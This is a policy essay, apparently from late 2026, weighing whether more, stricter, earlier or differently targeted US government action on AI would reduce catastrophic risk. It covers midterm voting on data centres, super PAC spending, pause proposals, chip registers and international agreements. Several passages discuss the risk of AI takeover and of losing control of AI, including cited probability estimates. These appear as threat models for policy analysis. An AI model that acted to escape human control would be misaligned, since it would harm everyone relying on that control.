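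Voters cared more in 2026. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 per cent of respondents in the NBC exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. The economy and corruption still ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who think AI does more harm than good also tend to oppose data centres near their homes. But voters may oppose data centres because they might raise electricity bills, so these votes don't show support for testing AI agents.

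If people push for "action on AI" without saying what kind, much of the extra action may concern electricity rather than safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, had 11 co-sponsors.

Safety may be easier for the two parties to agree on, though. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety and regulation, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then, Newsweek rated 13 as boosters. This is weak evidence that their AI views cost them their seats, since many Republicans who won may have been boosters too.

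Expert opinion is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't settle how much more governments should do. In the survey of machine-learning experts, 70 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but the experts weren't asked whether a government should pay for it or require it. AP reports that Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Someone could accept that figure and still think a particular law would make things worse.

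### How much one more push changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign raises the chance of Congress passing a safety law by the end of 2028 from 40 per cent to 42 per cent. The campaign deserves credit only for the two-point increase. If Congress would have passed the same law six months later anyway, the campaign's benefit is six extra months of the law.

Some people expect governments to catch up without much pressure. If Anyone Builds It, a site by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, criticises Google's chief executive for arguing that humanity becomes more likely to rally against the risk as it grows. If he is right, putting extra pressure on governments now matters less, but the federal record since 2023 offers little evidence for his view so far.

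The midterms show how hard it is to measure the effect of a push for more government action. Public First, a funding group with money from Anthropic and others who want stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Its rival Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. But Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without it.

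The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

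NDTV Profit reports that the attack on Bores also mobilised people who worry about AI, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of his employees objected. The group's only named Democratic donor later left. Backlash can therefore hurt industry lobbyists as well as safety campaigners.

Cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be called where they had spent money, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Her count combines the two industries, and the losses may have had other causes. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about prices and the war, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Even winning candidates may disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting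 Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

The industry may still be able to stop laws despite these defeats. Suppose a bill has a 70 per cent chance of getting past each of three independent obstacles: the House, 60 senators and the president. Its overall chance is about 34 per cent. If supporters make sure it gets past one of them, that chance rises to 49 per cent, but if opponents block it at any one, the chance falls to zero. Extra effort to pass a law therefore achieves most when the bill is already likely to get past the other obstacles.

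There is some evidence that pressure on governments works:

- Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, had promised that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but stopped new data centre permits after a public backlash. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and officials then shut down the automatic system responsible.
- In Canada, a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI got members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed.
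- Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws.

The Texas case is the clearest, because the governor reversed a policy he had boasted about. It also concerned data centres, where voters could see what they were objecting to. The Canadian hearings may lead to a law, but so far they are evidence that campaigners can get legislators' attention.

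### More attention

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to seek more attention from governments at all. The case against it starts with the effects of their own early warnings about powerful AI. These persuaded many people that nobody should build it, but they also persuaded a few that they should build it first, and may have helped to get DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started. Governments could split the same way, with some concluding that AI is dangerous and others that it is powerful. Since governments have armies and far more money, the second reaction could do more harm than it did among companies. For this reason, one supporter of a pause gave campaigning for one about even odds of doing more good than harm.

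Even if a campaign is as likely to raise the risk of catastrophe as to lower it, its expected effect may not be zero. If it has a 50 per cent chance of lowering the risk by two percentage points and a 50 per cent chance of raising it by one, it lowers the risk by half a point on average. The possible increase could also be larger than the possible decrease, so campaigners have to estimate the size of both.

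The founder of the campaign group PauseAI replied that it was too late to keep AI's power quiet, because ChatGPT had made it famous and companies were openly promising to transform the world. This argument is persuasive, and much more so in December 2026, now that two presidents have discussed superintelligence. The objection is that officials' attention is limited and a new campaign can still move AI up their list of priorities, though this matters less once AI is already at the top.

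Which AI risks campaigners bring to governments' attention may now matter more than how much attention governments pay. People told only that AI could help terrorists make weapons may conclude that their own government should have the best AI and guard it well. They have less reason to want it if they understand that its owner might lose control of it. Nuclear weapons can deter an enemy, but an engineered virus that would also kill its maker's own people is a poor deterrent. The more superintelligence resembles such a virus, the weaker the case for racing to build it.

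By this standard, much official attention is still going to the wrong things. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7 per cent raised concerns about losing control and under 1 per cent raised extinction. In the summer of 2026, the head of a think tank that lobbies governments argued that a lack of political will had become the main obstacle to making AI safe, because companies weren't even taking known precautions. He also thought a warning incident would change little unless officials already understood what it was a warning of. He acknowledges that his job gives him an interest in this conclusion.

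His argument also gives reason not to expect much from one meeting. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested ways to change minds, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Officials probably need to hear the same point several times from people who don't work together, so a second or third group making the case may add as much as the first.

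More government attention could do a lot of good if it leads to the right policy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world tries roughly as hard to prevent one as it does now, and at 19 per cent under a strong international agreement to slow down. On those figures, a campaign that made such an agreement one percentage point more likely would lower the risk by 0.26 points. If a race between states would raise the risk to 60 per cent, the campaign would do net harm only if it also made a race more than about 1.7 points more likely. Greenblatt's figures are rough guesses, and he had earlier put the risk under an agreement at 7 per cent.

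The evidence from 2026 suggests that attention from voters is safer than attention from the White House. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes a Republican lobbyist as saying that the message "beat China" hadn't resonated at all in places where it needed to. The president responded to voters' worries mainly by stressing American leadership. More attention to the risk of losing control is therefore probably good on balance, but more excitement about AI as a source of national power is probably bad.

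### More expertise

The case for more expertise is stronger. Marsh wrote in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025) that only a handful of people across the US government understood what AI companies were trying to build. He proposed that Congress set up a small two-year joint committee with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena companies, including for confidential information. He also wanted to bring specialists into the White House and the Commerce Department, for example by borrowing them from universities and nonprofits that would keep paying most of their salaries.

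Experts are useful whatever the government later decides. They can help Congress write a good rule, persuade a department to drop a bad one, or tell the president that a foreign project is less advanced than he fears. They also make the investigations that are already coming more useful, since a committee gains little by subpoenaing a million lines of agent logs if nobody on it can understand them.

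Marsh concedes that more talent could do more harm than good if it helps bad regulation pass or lets the president take control of the industry. He considers this a minor drawback, partly because the United States is structurally hard to take over. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes presidential control look like a more serious danger than it did when he wrote. Putting some of the new experts in Congress would help, because its members have conflicting interests and it doesn't command the military.

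Extra expertise also has diminishing returns. The first ten investigators would let the government check for itself instead of relying on what companies choose to show it. Another ten would let it check more companies. The two-hundredth investigator would add much less, unless the number of dangerous models had grown too. The US government had no investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, so each new investigator would still add a lot.

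### Stricter rules

The same is true of federal safety rules, because there are almost none. Requiring a few rich companies to report serious incidents would cost them little and give officials a good deal of information. Each further step would need a stronger case than the last, because outside audits would cost more, a power to suspend models would add a risk of abuse, and a ban on all frontier development would also give up the benefits of better models.

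Some campaigners want to skip the earlier steps and halt all frontier development. AP reports that a new group called Irreplaceable has launched a campaign of at least $1 million for such a halt, modelled on the 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. But Congress would have to pass the pause first, and its slowness could delay that too.

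Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* makes the most detailed case against a pause by someone who accepts that AI needs some safety policy. Leicht wrote it after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a ban on building data centres. He thinks AI has so far developed in fairly lucky circumstances. Several private companies lead it, they depend on huge data centres that governments can track, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears that a pause would undo these advantages.

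He argues that a pause could only pass with the votes of people who mainly care about jobs, electricity or the power of big companies. Those voters have larger lobbies than people who fear catastrophe, so they would decide the details. Politicians who want a victory before the next presidential primaries would pass the American part at once and leave the international treaty for later. He thinks money, chips and researchers would then move to countries with less interest in safety.

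The midterms support the first two steps. Stan reports that voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Refusing a data centre in one state doesn't make models trained elsewhere any safer. The third step is harder to judge. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill included strict limits on chip exports, which Leicht thinks would fail as supply chains moved. But that would take years, and even a two-year pause might be valuable if researchers used it well.

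Leicht also denies that an extreme proposal makes moderate ones look reasonable, an idea known as the radical flank effect. He points out that Senator Mark Warner and other moderate Democrats attacked the data centre ban within hours, using words such as "idiocy" and "China First". These attacks are better evidence that the proposal provoked a reaction than that it hurt moderate safety policy. In July Warner published his own plan, which included federal testing of AI models, according to Crowell & Moring. He may already have been planning it, but the fight over the ban evidently didn't stop him.

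Leicht's alternative begins with reporting duties, whistleblower protections, and officials who can use the information. Governments would then build a supervised market for independent audits and write narrow rules for whatever problems the auditors find. He thinks this could take months to years. That is fast enough if dangerous AI is ten years away, but if it is two years away, governments could still be building the audit market when it arrives.

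American rules somewhat stricter than people now expect would probably help, since the expected rules are so weak. A long pause in one country is much riskier.

### Earlier rules

Acting earlier is most useful where delay makes the task harder. Marsh gives the example of checking that the United States and China are keeping to an agreement. Every year there are more AI chips, and China makes more of its own, so it gets harder to prove that neither side is hiding any. He suggests starting a register of the chips' locations now. He thinks intelligence agencies could find most large data centres without anyone's permission, because they use so much power and give off so much heat.

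He also wants the government to pay for equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Without it, an agreement to stop training would mean unplugging chips that earn companies most of their money, and the companies would lobby hard against the agreement. Developing and testing the equipment takes time, so a government that waited for a crisis wouldn't have it in time.

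The case for hurrying is weaker for complicated laws. A bill that sets out which models are too dangerous to release needs tests that work. A duty to report incidents is much easier to write early, because the reports would be useful even if the definition of an incident needed fixing a year later. A law passed in early 2027 could cover the next break-in, but waiting until 2029 for a better one would be too late.

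### A different mix

A government can also improve its response without doing more overall. In the earlier invented example with useful rules, ineffective rules and state racing, shifting probability from racing to useful rules adds nearly twice as much as shifting it from ineffective rules to useful ones. Persuading officials to drop a reckless project may therefore be worth more than persuading them to fix an ineffective rule.

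American policy now leans towards promoting AI, though CBS News found that more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Democrats could shift the balance a little through the spending bills they will control, such as by moving money from speeding up AI to testing it. This would not require a new regulator, but Trump could veto the bills.

For some policies, nobody knows whether more or less would be better. Export controls are one, as Marsh explains, because they affect how much each side wants an agreement. A larger American lead gives China more reason to seek a deal, but it gives the United States less reason to accept one. Tighter controls might therefore help if China is the reluctant side, but if both sides are nearly ready to agree, they could prevent a deal by making the race look safer to Washington.

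### When a rule needs most countries to join

Additional government action can sometimes do more good than the action before it. An audit rule does some good even if only one country adopts it, but a worldwide limit on training may do almost nothing until nearly every country that could host the training has joined. Leicht thinks a pause would fail if even one important country stayed out, because investors and researchers would go there.

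Suppose an agreement needs five countries, and each decides independently whether to join. If each has a 50 per cent chance of joining, the joint chance that all five do is about 3 per cent. Extra diplomacy that raises each country's chance to 60 per cent brings the joint chance to about 8 per cent. If each country starts at 80 per cent, the same ten-point increase raises the joint chance from 33 to 59 per cent. Early efforts therefore look almost useless when judged by their immediate results, even though later efforts depend on them.

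Success may also require fewer countries than Leicht suggests. A country that stays out still needs advanced chips, and he himself says that democracies control most of the supply chain. Controlling chips can therefore substitute for some signatures, at least until other countries can make their own chips. If each of the five countries had an 80 per cent chance of joining, needing any four instead of all five would raise the chance of success from about 33 per cent to about 74.

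Yudkowsky and Soares believe that only strong international measures could prevent a catastrophe, and *If Anyone Builds It* adds that even an international collaboration probably wouldn't be enough. If they are right, an American audit law can't prevent a catastrophe by itself, but it could still matter by changing the chance of stronger measures. A worldwide halt would need a register of chips, trained inspectors and a working channel between Washington and Beijing, so creating these is useful preparation. A limit on how long children can talk to chatbots may be a good law, but it does nothing to prepare for a halt. A one-country pause could be harmful if it moved development to a country whose government would never agree to a worldwide halt.

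Partial steps could also do harm by falsely reassuring people, as a bad audit can. Campaigners can reduce this risk by saying that a reporting law is only a first step, though some will be tempted to call it a victory.

People who find Yudkowsky and Soares persuasive should also allow for the chance that the two writers are wrong. Suppose ordinary regulation has a 50 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe if AI develops slowly and no chance if it develops very fast, while a campaign for a worldwide halt has a 5 per cent chance either way. Someone who thinks slow development is 80 per cent likely should give ordinary regulation a 40 per cent chance of working. The two approaches are equally promising only to someone who is 90 per cent sure that development will be very fast. These numbers are invented too. A country can also pursue both approaches, especially when the first steps are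 the same.
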